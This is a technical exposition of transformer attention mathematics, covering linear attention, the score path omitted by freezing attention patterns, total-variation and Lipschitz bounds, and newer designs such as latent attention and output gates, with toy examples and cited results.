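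Many versions stay closer to the softmax. They choose a function φ that turns each query and key into a list of features, so that φ(q) · φ(k) approximates the exponential:

r_i = (sum over j ≤ i of v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ) φ(q_i) / (φ(q_i) · sum over j ≤ i of φ(k_j))

If the features are positive, the weights are again positive and sum to one, so the write lies inside the convex hull and the head cannot set all its weights to zero.

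### The context as a small program

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that C_i works like the weight matrix of a second network. In designs Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, a "slow" network, whose weights stay fixed after training, writes the "fast" weights of another network as it processes its input. In linear attention, W_Q, W_K and W_V are the slow weights and C_i holds the fast ones. Apart from normalisation, the two designs are mathematically the same.

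C_i is also a memory that stores values under keys. If it stores the value (2, 0) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 3) under the key (0, 1), its rows are (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns (2, 0). If it then stores the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 1), the first row becomes (3, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 0) because the new key overlaps with the old one. When keys have d entries, C_i can hold at most d items without such interference. A softmax head keeps every key and value separately, so it has no such fixed limit, but its memory grows with the text.

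Simple addition is also a poor way to update an entry. If the key (1, 0) appears again with the value (5, 0), the original matrix would return (7, 0), the sum of the old and new values. Schlag and colleagues therefore have the model look up the old value first and add only the difference, multiplied by a learned number between 0 and 1. If that number is 1, the query returns (5, 0).

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, also read attention as one network setting the weights of another, but they add up heads instead of positions. The output of a whole attention layer at position i is

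sum over j of (sum over heads of A_ij W_OV) x_j

where each head has its own A and W_OV. The inner sum is a single matrix for each pair of positions. If one head gives a source a weight of 0.7 and another gives it 0.1, the layer applies 0.7 times the first head's W_OV plus 0.1 times the second's. The list of weights, one for each head, works as a short code that selects an operation from a fixed set of ingredients. This is an exact rearrangement and holds for softmax attention too.

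Schug and colleagues tested whether trained models use the code in this way. On tasks that combined familiar subtasks in new ways, they could predict from the code which subtasks the network was carrying out. They also changed linear attention by making each selected operation nonlinear and normalising the weights across heads instead of positions. These changes improved results on new combinations in abstract reasoning tasks, including a symbolic version of the Raven's matrices intelligence test.

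### How far softmax heads are from linear attention

Softmax heads can approximate linear attention when their scores are small. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained one layer of softmax attention on lists of number pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, with the task of predicting y for a new x. With two heads, training produced one positive and one negative head, whose scores had opposite signs and whose writes did too.

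To see why this works, consider the examples (2, 4) and (0, 0), which follow the rule y = 2x. Let the first head's scores be 0.1 times the product of the new x and each example's x, and let the second head's scores be the negatives of these. For a new x of 1, the first head averages the y values to about 2.20 and the second to about 1.80. Both are close to 2, the plain average of the examples. Subtracting the second result from the first removes this average and leaves a part that grows almost in proportion to the new x, about 0.40 for a new x of 1 and 0.79 for a new x of 2. Multiplying these differences by 5 gives about 1.99 and 3.95, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

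The pair of heads comes close to performing one step of gradient descent on the examples, a behavior earlier research had found in linear attention. The pair predicts better than a single softmax head. It also keeps working on lists longer than those in training because softmax always averages, whereas linear attention has to be rescaled according to the list's length.

The approximation is much worse for large scores, which heads in language models often have. A common approximation replaces exp(s) with 1 + s + s²/2. At s = 0.5 this gives 1.625 instead of 1.649. At s = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148, and at s = −3 it gives 2.5 instead of 0.05. The best matches therefore get too little weight, and sources that would get almost none under softmax get too much.

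Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Dimensions Are Equal*, measured the resulting error in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They recorded queries, keys and values from three layers on texts of 4,096 tokens, then computed the heads' outputs with the softmax and with five approximations, including their own, OAL. The table gives the squared error relative to the true output, before and after multiplication by W_O.

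The last column comes from a separate test in which the softmax was replaced in all but the first and last layers and the models were briefly retrained. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better.

| Method | Error before W_O | Error after W_O | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0 | 0 | 10.89 |
| OAL | 0.432 | 0.595 | 27.50 |
| DiJiang | 0.474 | 0.631 | 36.05 |
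| TaylorShift | 0.490 | 0.649 | 39.50 |
| Performer | 0.569 | 0.710 | 37.03 |
| SpectraFormer | 0.585 | 0.772 | 34.78 |

These errors are large, since a method that always output zero would score 1 on the usual definition of relative error. Error and perplexity are only loosely related, as SpectraFormer had the largest error but the second-best perplexity among the replacements. The perplexity gap was wider in Llama-3.2-1B, where softmax scored 8.19 and OAL scored 32.99. More retraining might narrow it. Sun and colleagues didn't test larger models.

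Much of the error came from the few query and key coordinates that contribute most to the scores. With only these coordinates approximated, about 5.5% of the total, the four older methods still produced 38% to 65% of their full error.

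## What is lost when the attention pattern is held fixed

A change to a vector in the residual stream can alter a head's write through the value path, by changing the vectors u_j that the head moves, or through the score path, by changing the attention scores and therefore the weights on those vectors. Holding a recorded attention pattern fixed keeps the value path and removes the score path. For small changes, the derivative of the write gives the exact size of the removed effect.

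### The full derivative

The vector x_j affects the write at position i through its value and its key, and also through the query if j = i. The effect through the value is the simplest because the attention weights stay the same. Through the value alone, changing x_j by a small vector dx adds A_ij W_OV dx to the write.

The key and the query act through the scores, so the next step is to find how the write responds to a single score. If s_ij rises by a small amount ε, the softmax raises the weight on source j by ε A_ij (1 − A_ij) and lowers the weight on every other source m by ε A_ij A_im. Multiplying these changes by the vectors u_m and adding them up gives

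change in h_i = ε A_ij (u_j − h_i)

Raising a source's score therefore pulls the write straight towards that source's vector.

A change dx at the source alters its key by W_K dx, and so its score by (W_Kᵀ q_i)ᵀ dx / √d_head. A change at the destination alters the query, which affects the scores of all the sources at once. The full derivative is

∂h_i/∂x_j = A_ij W_OV + A_ij (u_j − h_i)(W_Kᵀ q_i)ᵀ / √d_head

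plus, when j = i, the query part

Cov_i W_Q / √d_head, where Cov_i = sum over m ≤ i of A_im (u_m − h_i)(k_m − k̄_i)ᵀ

Here k̄_i is the average key under the attention weights, so Cov_i is the weighted covariance of the vectors u_m and the keys. If sources whose keys have larger components in some direction also supply larger u_m, turning the query toward that direction makes the write larger. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the same split into a value pathway and a score pathway.

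In the toy head, the value, key and query each read a different coordinate of the stream, so their terms are separate. At position 3, the attention weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the third coordinate of the write is 0.5. The table shows how fast that coordinate changes.

| Vector changed | First coordinate (value) | Second coordinate (key) | Third coordinate (query) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
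| x_2 | 0.5 | −0.625 | 0 |
| x_3 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.520 |

The key column sums to zero because adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax. Holding the attention pattern fixed keeps the value column and sets the other two to zero.

### The rank bound still holds

Every u_m equals W_O v_m, and h_i equals W_O r_i, so W_O can be taken out of every term. For a source before the destination, the derivative becomes

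∂h_i/∂x_j = A_ij W_O [W_V + (v_j − r_i)(W_Kᵀ q_i)ᵀ / √d_head]

The query part of the derivative also has W_O on its left, so the derivative has rank at most d_head and every change in the write lies in the column space of W_O. This holds for large changes too, because every write lies in that space. The softmax therefore makes the head nonlinear but does not add to the directions it can write.

Letting the attention pattern vary adds to what the head can read. If W_V maps a change in the input to zero, a head with a fixed pattern doesn't respond to it, but the real head may, because W_Q and W_K can read directions that W_V doesn't. For one destination and one earlier source, the part of the head's linearized response that comes through the key has rank 1. It reads only the direction W_Kᵀ q_i, which depends on the destination's query, so two destinations can respond to different directions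 in the same source.

### Small changes

One might expect a fixed pattern to become accurate if the change is small enough. In general it doesn't, because the omitted term shrinks at the same rate as the effect itself. Suppose the first two coordinates of x_1 in the toy head rise together:

| Rise in both coordinates | Actual change in the write | Fixed pattern | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
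| 0.1 | 0.1799 | 0.1 | 0.175 |
| 0.01 | 0.01755 | 0.01 | 0.0175 |

The fixed pattern misses 44% of the larger change and 43% of the smaller one. The full derivative misses 2.7% and 0.3%.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) draws the same distinction for guaranteed bounds on a head's output. The error of a first-order bound shrinks in proportion to the size of the allowed changes, so it remains a fixed fraction of the change in output, while the error of a second-order bound shrinks with the square of that size. By this standard, holding the pattern fixed gives a first-order approximation, and using the full derivative gives a second-order one.

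### Large changes and the total-variation bound

Replacing a word is not a small change, so the derivative alone isn't enough. Let A′_ij and u′_j be the weights and source vectors after some change of any size. The fixed pattern predicts the sum of A_ij u′_j, and its error is

error = sum over j ≤ i of (A′_ij − A_ij) u′_j

The total variation distance (TV) between the two rows of weights is half the sum of |A′_ij − A_ij|. It equals the share of the attention that moves from some sources to others. The sources that gain weight gain TV in total, and the rest lose the same amount, so

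error = TV × (average u′ of the gaining sources − average u′ of the losing sources)

where each source counts in proportion to the weight it gains or loses. Both averages lie in the convex hull of the vectors u′_j. No two points of a convex hull are further apart than its two most distant corners, which gives

|error| ≤ TV × (largest distance between two of the u′_j)

Changing the second coordinate of x_1 from ln 2 to ln 6 raises the toy head's first score by ln 3. The exponentials become 6, 1 and 1, the weights become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the write rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Holding the pattern fixed still gives 0.5. The derivative gives 0.5 + 0.75 × ln 3, or about 1.32, which is slightly too high because the write moves towards u_1 more slowly as it gets closer.

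A quarter of the attention has moved, so TV is 0.25. The source that gained attention supplies 2 and the sources that lost it supply −1 on average, so the error is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The two most distant vectors are 2 and −2, so the bound is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The error would reach the bound if all the attention that moved came from the second source.

If the first coordinate of x_1 also rises from 1 to 3, its value becomes 6 and the write becomes 4.25, a total change of 3.75. Changing only the value would have added 2, and changing only the score would have added 0.75. The remaining 1 is the interaction between the two changes, the extra weight of 0.25 times the extra value of 4. Holding the pattern fixed gives a write of 2.5, which leaves out both this interaction and the effect of the score. A large change therefore can't be divided uniquely between the value path and the score path.

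The bound also shows when freezing the pattern introduces no error. If all the attended sources supply the same vector as each other, both before and after the change, shifting weight among them doesn't affect the write. Lu (2026) proves the corresponding result for training in *Mean Mode Screaming*. When all the values in a row of attention are equal, the gradient with respect to that row's scores is exactly zero. The loss is equally sensitive to every weight, and the weights must sum to one, so redistributing attention cannot reduce the loss.

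Lu encountered this in a 400-layer image-generation network. In a failed run, the vectors at different positions became nearly identical. The gradients for W_Q and W_K fell by roughly four orders of magnitude, while those for W_O remained nonzero. With the values so similar, training could still change what the heads wrote but could barely change where they attended.

TV can also be bounded by how much the scores change. As the scores move from their old values to their new ones, the rate at which each weight changes is that weight times the difference between its own score's change and the weighted average change. It follows that

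TV ≤ (largest score change − smallest score change) / 4

Ataei uses this result, among others, to argue that the softmax itself is well behaved, since the constant doesn't depend on the length of the text or the width of the head. In the toy example, the bound is (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.275, close to the actual value of 0.25. The bound is uninformative when score changes differ by 4 or more, because TV cannot exceed 1.

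### Saturation

A head is saturated when nearly all its attention is on one source. To see why small changes in the scores then have little effect, let m be the average that the head would write if it left out source j. Since u_j − h_i = (1 − A_ij)(u_j − m), the response of the write to the score s_ij is

A_ij (1 − A_ij)(u_j − m)

The factor A_ij (1 − A_ij) is largest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half. At a weight of 0.99 it is 0.0099.

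Suppose the toy head has weights 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, with the same values 2, −2 and 0. It writes 1.97, and the first source's score exceeds each of the others by ln 198, or about 5.29. The table shows what happens as that score falls.

| Fall in the first score | Weight on the first source | Actual change in the write | Change predicted by the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
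| 2 | 0.931 | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.831 | −0.48 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.645 | −1.04 | −0.12 |
| ln 198 | 0.333 | −1.97 | −0.16 |

Holding the pattern fixed predicts no change in any row. The full derivative does only slightly better, accounting for about 8% of the change by the last row. A tiny gradient on the score path therefore doesn't show that the head's choice of source is unimportant, because the head may depend entirely on a comparison in which the first source scores much higher.

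Attention sinks raise the same problem. In the earlier example, raising the scores of both ordinary sources by 6 increased their share of the attention from 0.024 to 0.910, but the derivative at the starting point predicts a share of only about 0.17. An analyst who relies on gradients could easily conclude that such a head is permanently off.

The gradient can bypass a saturated attention head through the residual connection, which adds an identity matrix to each layer's derivative. Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, claim that even one layer with highly concentrated attention can severely restrict the gradient to all earlier layers, because the product of successive attention layers' derivatives can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. But with the identity matrix added to each factor, a low-rank attention derivative needn't limit the rank of the product. Even within the saturated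 head, only the gradient through the attention scores becomes negligible. At an attention weight of 0.99, the derivative along the value path to the attended source is still 0.99 W_OV.

### No limit on the rate of change

When the softmax is not saturated, the score path can be extremely large. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that changing the input never changes the output by more than K times as much. A head with a fixed pattern has such a constant because it is a linear map. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ordinary dot-product attention has no such constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

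The proof uses a destination whose vector is zero, so its query is zero and every source gets the same weight. A small change to the destination's vector makes the query nonzero, and the sources' keys determine how fast the scores separate. In one dimension, if the vectors serve as both keys and values, the covariance in the query part becomes a variance. This variance has no upper limit, because the source vectors can be arbitrarily far apart.

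For example, let the stream have one dimension and set all four matrices of the head to 1. Positions 1 and 2 hold 10 and −10, and position 3 holds 0. At position 3, all three positions get weight 1/3, so the head writes 0. The value path contributes 1/3 to the derivative of this write with respect to x_3, while the query part contributes the variance of the three values, 200/3 ≈ 66.7. Moving x_3 from 0 to 0.01 changes the write by about 0.669, compared with 0.0033 under the fixed pattern. If positions 1 and 2 held 100 and −100, the query part would be about 6,667.

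The write still can't leave the range of the values. If x_3 rises to 1, nearly all the weight is on the first source and the write is almost 10, so raising x_3 further has little effect. The derivative is steep because the weights switch rapidly from an even average to a single source.

Kim and colleagues warn that this behaviour could cause unstable training when some inputs are close to zero and others are large. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't prevent it, so they propose another attention score, the negative squared distance between the query and the key, with the same matrix producing both. In the example above, before scaling, sources at distance 10 from the destination would have weights proportional to exp(−100), so they would contribute almost nothing to the variance. Kim and colleagues prove that a full layer of this kind has a Lipschitz constant. When changes are measured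 by their largest coordinate, the upper bound they give for this constant grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the text's length.

The negative result for dot products matters less if the inputs are bounded, since a smooth function on a closed and bounded set always has a Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes this point about real inputs, which come from a finite set and so can't be arbitrarily large. But the constant can still be large. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, the bound for dot-product attention grows with text length and input size.

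Most such bounds ignore the attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) tries to correct this with a bound that depends on them. The weights matter because the query part of the derivative above can be as large as the spread of the sources allows when the pattern is even, but almost vanishes at saturation.

Ataei finds that a varying query also makes a head's worst case hard to calculate. If only the sources vary, within boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the furthest the write can move in a given direction in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A score contains the product of a query and a key, so when both change, their changes multiply.

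Standard methods for bounding the head's output treat its operations one at a time, so they can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. On every head of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Holding the pattern fixed avoids these difficulties only because it rules out changes in the scores.

### The score path before training

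None of these examples shows how large the omitted part is in a real model. Chowdhury argues that it vanishes in a very wide network with random initial weights. The scores are then close to zero, so the weights at destination i are all about 1/i. The score path also has an additional factor of order 1/√d_head, which would be about one eighth for a head dimension of 64.

The argument depends on how large the initial queries and keys are. If their components have a variance of 1, as in the calculation by Vaswani and colleagues, the scores have a typical size of 1 at any head dimension, so the pattern is uneven even in a very wide head. Small initial weights bring the scores closer to zero.

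Chowdhury used the value path to predict how strongly each position in a text influences the final one in an untrained model. The predicted influence is highest at the two ends of the text and low in the middle. In a randomly initialised Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and texts of 2,048 tokens, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured influence.

The correlation strongly supports the predicted shape but is little evidence of the score path's size. The key part of the derivative contains the same factor A_ij as the value path. If the weights are even and the vectors random, the key part should follow nearly the same curve across positions as the value path, so a substantial score path could leave the correlation almost unchanged.

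Chowdhury also trained the model for 100 steps and measured the influence of each position during training. Within about 50 steps, sharp spikes appeared on the smooth curve, which Chowdhury attributes to the score path becoming active. But training also makes the attention weights uneven, which produces spikes on the value path too. Chowdhury measured only the total derivative, so the results can't separate the two paths' contributions.

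### How well value-weighted attention tracks the full derivative

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared a fixed-pattern score for each token with the token's influence in a trained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The score averages A_ij |u_j| over all destinations and sums the results over every head. The influence is the size of the derivative of the model's logits with respect to the token's embedding, summed over output positions. The researchers estimated it from a random sample of output positions because the full calculation would take a lot of compute.

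Over 85 documents, the average rank correlation was 0.635 with the general effect of position in the text removed. It was 0.534 when the attention weights were not multiplied by the length of u_j. When the two quantities came from different documents, the correlation was 0.022.

A correlation of 0.635 leaves more than half of the variation in the ranks unexplained, and the missing score path is only one possible reason. The full derivative also passes through the MLPs, layer normalisation and chains of heads in different layers. Maiorca and colleagues justify leaving out these chains by assuming that attention spreads fairly evenly, but they acknowledge that their exact condition cannot hold in a causal model. The correlation also compares only the order of the tokens, so estimates made with a fixed pattern could be wrong about the size of every effect without lowering it.

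Much of the agreement may reflect which words matter for predicting the text, whatever mechanism a model uses to process them, so it doesn't have to come from the value path either. Maiorca and colleagues also measured token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention, and compared it with the average attention profile of dozens of transformers on the same text. The four Mamba models had correlations of 0.42 to 0.47, nearly as high as the 0.50 for Qwen2.5-0.5B in the same test.

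### Adding the key and query parts

In a separate analysis, Maiorca and colleagues tested whether the heads in a layer cancel one another. They calculated the derivative of single attention layers from the value path alone, then added the key part and finally the query part. For each version, they divided the size of the heads' combined derivative by the sum of the sizes of their separate derivatives. The figures in brackets show what this ratio would be if the heads' derivatives were perpendicular.

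| Model | Value | Value and key | Value, key and query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.387 (0.423) | 0.395 (0.425) | 0.376 (0.401) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.216 (0.258) | 0.226 (0.265) | 0.221 (0.258) |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.283 (0.295) | 0.458 (0.459) | 0.448 (0.449) |
| Pythia-410M, untrained | 0.262 (0.262) | 0.262 (0.262) | 0.262 (0.262) |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.382 (0.392) | 0.448 (0.454) | 0.435 (0.441) |

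The ratios are close to those in brackets, so there is little cancellation, even in TinyLlama, which has the most. Cancellation also hardly affected the ranking of source positions, so it can't explain much of the gap between 0.635 and 1.

The table doesn't give the size of the key part, but the bracketed figures give some indication of it. For N perpendicular heads of equal size, the ratio would be 1/√N. In OPT-1.3B, the value path's ratio of 0.295 corresponds to about 11 such heads, and the ratio of 0.459 after adding the key part corresponds to about 5. The key part must therefore be large enough in a few heads for them to dominate their layers. In the trained Pythia-410M, the same calculation shows a drop from about 6.5 heads to about 5.

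In Qwen2.5-0.5B the figure barely changes. The key part may be small there, or it may be spread over the heads in the same proportions as the value path. Both explanations are also possible for the untrained Pythia model, but a second measurement suggests that its key part isn't negligible. When Maiorca and colleagues measured the size of each derivative by its largest singular value, the ratio fell from 0.138 to 0.117 after they added the key part.

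They also tested how quickly the whole model's derivative changes as an embedding moves. They moved a single embedding slightly in a random direction and compared the relative change in the derivative with the relative size of the step. The two were of the same order in every model they tested, so a 1% change to an embedding changes the derivative by very roughly 1%. Replacing a word usually moves the embedding much further, so even a derivative that includes the score path may predict the result poorly.

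### How much attention moves

Applying the total-variation bound requires a measured TV. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, reports a typical value of 0.05 for six first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, using 100 texts from a collection of web pages. This is the TV between the true attention pattern and one recomputed with simplified keys, in which the effects of the token and its position add up. Gibson used a version of the same bound to limit the error in an MLP neuron's input to at most 5% of the difference between the largest and smallest contributions that any source could make.

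Both patterns came from the same text, so 0.05 is the error of an approximation that still responds to the tokens. It doesn't measure how far attention moves when the text changes. The six heads spread their attention broadly and depend only weakly on content, which makes them easier to approximate than a head that attends mainly to one particular token. An error of 5% of the range can still matter for these broad heads, because averaging many sources often produces a write that is small compared with the range. Gibson expects the errors to be unimportant for neurons that add up evidence from many tokens.

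Gibson then fixed the softmax denominator instead, taking it from a separate "calibration text". The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the sources, and each numerator still depended on its source's token. With a constant denominator, each token makes a separate contribution, and the contributions add up. This was enough to find neurons that respond to the general character of a text, such as one that distinguishes British and Commonwealth spelling from American spelling. The denominators were fairly stable across ordinary web text, but code produced outliers in some heads.

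Other heads can redirect most of their attention after a small edit. When Luger and colleagues replaced one country's name in the passage about Zambia, at least 79% of that row's attention must have moved, about 16 times the share Gibson measured.

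## Layer normalisation, position encodings and newer attention designs

The formula h_i = sum of A_ij W_OV x_j describes a head made of four matrices and a softmax. Real models add other operations around the head, and many open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) released since 2025 also change the head itself. Most of these changes affect the attention weights or the length of the vector the head writes, and only a few rule out describing a head with a single W_OV.

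### Layer normalisation

In current models, a head reads a normalised copy of the stream vector. The most common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square ρ of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

norm(x_j) = γ ⊙ x_j / ρ_j

The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying by γ in this way is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix, diag(γ), which W_V can absorb:

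h_i = sum over j ≤ i of (A_ij / ρ_j) W_O W_V diag(γ) x_j

The gain changes the singular values and read directions, so an analyst should fold it into W_V before decomposing W_OV. It can't raise the rank above d_head. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that removes one dimension, so W_V can absorb it too.

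The scale ρ_j depends on x_j, so it is a second source of nonlinearity besides the softmax. Analysts usually freeze it, as they do the attention pattern. Ferrando and colleagues describe LayerNorm with a constant scale as a linear map plus a constant. With every scale and attention pattern fixed at its recorded value, an attention-only model with normalisation is again linear in its tokens, apart from constants.

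For a small change dx in x_j, the normalised vector (before the gain) changes by

(1/ρ_j) × (dx − the part of dx that lies along x_j)

A frozen scale leaves out the subtraction. Take x_j = (3, 4), which has length 5. Doubling this vector doesn't change its normalised copy, but with a frozen scale the copy doubles. Adding (−0.4, 0.3), which is perpendicular to x_j, raises the length only to 5.025, so the frozen scale is off by 0.5%. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, a random small change is nearly perpendicular to x_j, so freezing the scale causes little error.

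The effect is much larger when a change removes a dominant part of the vector. Suppose one coordinate of a 768-dimensional vector is 100 and the others are all 1 or −1. Setting the large coordinate to zero reduces the scale by a factor of 3.7, so every other coordinate of the normalised copy grows by that factor. The massive activations at attention sinks are an extreme case.

Elhage and colleagues think of the scale as a number that reweights all the paths through a normalisation. Paths through different layers pass through different normalisations, so their sizes are hard to compare. Elhage and colleagues suggest training models with batch normalisation, whose scale is fixed once training ends and would fold completely into the weights.

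### Biases

A value bias b_V only adds the constant W_O b_V to every write. LayerNorm's learned bias also adds a constant after passing through W_V. Many recent models have neither bias. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully documented training run and no biases. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception, with biases on their queries, keys and values according to *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026).

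Biases on queries and keys change the dot product to

(q_i + b_Q) · (k_j + b_K) = q_i · k_j + b_Q · k_j + (q_i · b_K + b_Q · b_K)

The term b_Q · k_j adds the same amount to source j's score at every destination. The terms in brackets are the same for every source, so an ordinary softmax cancels them.

### Rotary encoding and other changes to the scores

A head also needs to know where tokens are. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of query and key coordinates through an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_i is the rotation for position i, the score becomes

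s_ij = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j) / √d_head = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d_head

The rotations of the query and key combine into one that depends only on the distance between their positions. For example, if a pair of coordinates turns by 30 degrees per position, a query and key that are both (1, 0) before rotation have a dot product of 1 at distance 0, 0.87 at distance 1 and 0 at distance 3. The head therefore has a separate query-key matrix for each distance, each with a rank of at most d_head.

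Both gpt-oss and Open-1B use rotary encoding. The formula in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) shows that the rotation takes place inside the softmax, so it leaves W_OV unchanged. It also adds no position information to the residual stream.

Other common additions also affect only the scores. Open-1B applies RMSNorm to its queries and keys to keep the scores from growing too large. *OPEN-1B* describes the product of the learned gains as an attention temperature, which can still sharpen the softmax without limit. *Gemma 2* (2024), on a family of open models from Google, describes a cap that keeps scores within a fixed range. Many models also restrict some layers to a window of recent tokens (512 in Open-1B and 128 in gpt-oss), which sets all weights outside it to zero.

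### Heads that share values

Grouped-query attention shrinks a model's growing store of keys and values by letting several heads use the same ones. Each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O, so for head h in group g

W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_V(g)

All the heads in a group therefore read the same subspace of the stream, but they can attend to different positions and write in different directions. Their singular read directions can also differ, because W_O(h) affects how the SVD divides the shared subspace. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) specifies 64 query heads of dimension 64 and 8 key-value heads in each layer, with a stream 2,880 wide. Open-1B has 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads.

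Sharing values between heads lowers the bound on the layer's rank without changing the bound for a single head. If each of the 64 heads in gpt-oss had its own values, together they could read the whole residual stream. With 8 shared sets of values, they can read at most 8 × 64 = 512 dimensions, about 18% of the stream's width. One layer therefore couldn't copy the whole stream vector from a position, even if every head attended to it.

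Multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design, instead compresses each source vector into one short vector, the latent, and computes every head's keys and values from it. Leaving out normalisation,

c_j = W_D x_j,  v_j(h) = W_U(h) c_j,  W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_U(h) W_D

where W_D projects down to the latent and W_U(h) projects up to the head's values. Each head still has a fixed value-output matrix. Its rank can't exceed the head dimension or the length of the latent, and no head in the layer can read anything outside the row space of W_D. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that expands one latent into 16 key-value heads. *Kimi K3*, the model card of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, lists latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers. These layers have no position encoding, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

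Motif 3 normalises its latent before expanding it, which divides every value by the latent's scale. If the stream vector has already passed through RMSNorm, the scale factor ρ_j from that step cancels on the value path, because normalising a vector gives the same result whatever its length. Changes to x_j that W_D maps to zero then have no effect on the values, whereas in an ordinary head such changes still rescale the values through ρ_j.

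Motif 3 also pairs its ordinary "signal" heads with "noise" heads and subtracts the noise results, each multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1 that depends on the destination. If both heads in a pair use the same values, this is equivalent to one head with the weights

A_ij(signal) − λ_i A_ij(noise)

A combined weight can be zero, as in the earlier example of two heads with opposite gains. It can also be negative, so such a unit isn't restricted to averages of the vectors u_j.

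### Compressed sources in DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek-V4 shares more than either design. Each layer has a single key-value head, whose entries serve as both keys and values, so the scores and the writes depend on the same projection of the stream. To shorten the store, the model also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the formula for its more heavily compressed layers, which in column notation is

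entry for a block = sum over j in the block of S_j ⊙ (W_KV x_j)

S_j contains a separate weight for each coordinate, computed by a softmax over the tokens in the block. If we ignore normalisation and position encoding, the matrix that maps token j to its contribution to the write is W_O diag(S_j) W_KV. Because this matrix depends on the text, no single W_OV describes the head, but every write stays in the column space of W_O.

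DeepSeek-V4 is also an exception to the rule that rotary encoding affects only the scores. Its keys also serve as values, so rotating the keys rotates the values too. The model therefore applies the reverse rotation for position i to part of each head's result, which leaves a rotation by the distance j − i between W_KV and W_O. As a result, the vector each head writes depends on how far away the source is.

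On the output side, the model divides its heads into groups and first projects each group's results to fewer dimensions. This projection is linear, so each head still has an output matrix, but all the heads in a group write into the same limited subspace.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model whose upper 20 layers compute their keys and values for the full text from the stream after layer 20. A head in layer 30 therefore applies its key and value matrices to source vectors that contain nothing written by layers 21 to 29. In the expansion into paths, virtual heads made from two of these upper-layer heads disappear, because the second can't read the first one's write as a value. Each layer also keeps a window of recent tokens with keys and values computed from its own input, so those paths survive over short distances.

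### Output gates

In all the designs above except the compressed layers, W_V and W_O multiply each other with at most a scale or a rotation between them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested what happens when an input-dependent gate separates them. Most of the researchers belong to Alibaba's Qwen team. Their best version multiplies each coordinate of a head's result by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the destination's normalised stream vector:

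g_i = sigmoid(W_g norm(x_i))

h_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ r_i) = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij W_O diag(g_i) W_V x_j

The value-output matrix W_O diag(g_i) W_V now differs between destinations. The head still writes only to the column space of W_O, and the matrix has rank at most d_head.

A gated head can avoid the "keep ... in bay" error. Suppose one value coordinate of "keep" raises "mind" by 3 and another raises "bay" by 2, with the attention weights of 0.6 from "in" and 0.4 from "at" used earlier. If the gates are (0.9, 0.1) at "in" and (0.1, 0.9) at "at", the head adds these amounts:

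| Destination | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 1.62 | 0.12 |
| "at" | 0.12 | 0.72 |

The rows are no longer multiples of each other. The gate also removes most of the freedom to re-factor W_OV, because applying a matrix M that mixes value coordinates before an entry-by-entry gate generally gives a different result from applying it after. It may therefore make sense to ask what an individual value coordinate represents in such a head.

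Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the gate. Since W_V and W_O merge into one low-rank linear map, a nonlinearity between them should make the head more expressive. The trained gate values are also mostly near zero, with a mean of 0.116, which filters out content irrelevant to the destination. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge and is scored in per cent.

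| Change to the model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Gate on each coordinate of r_i | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |
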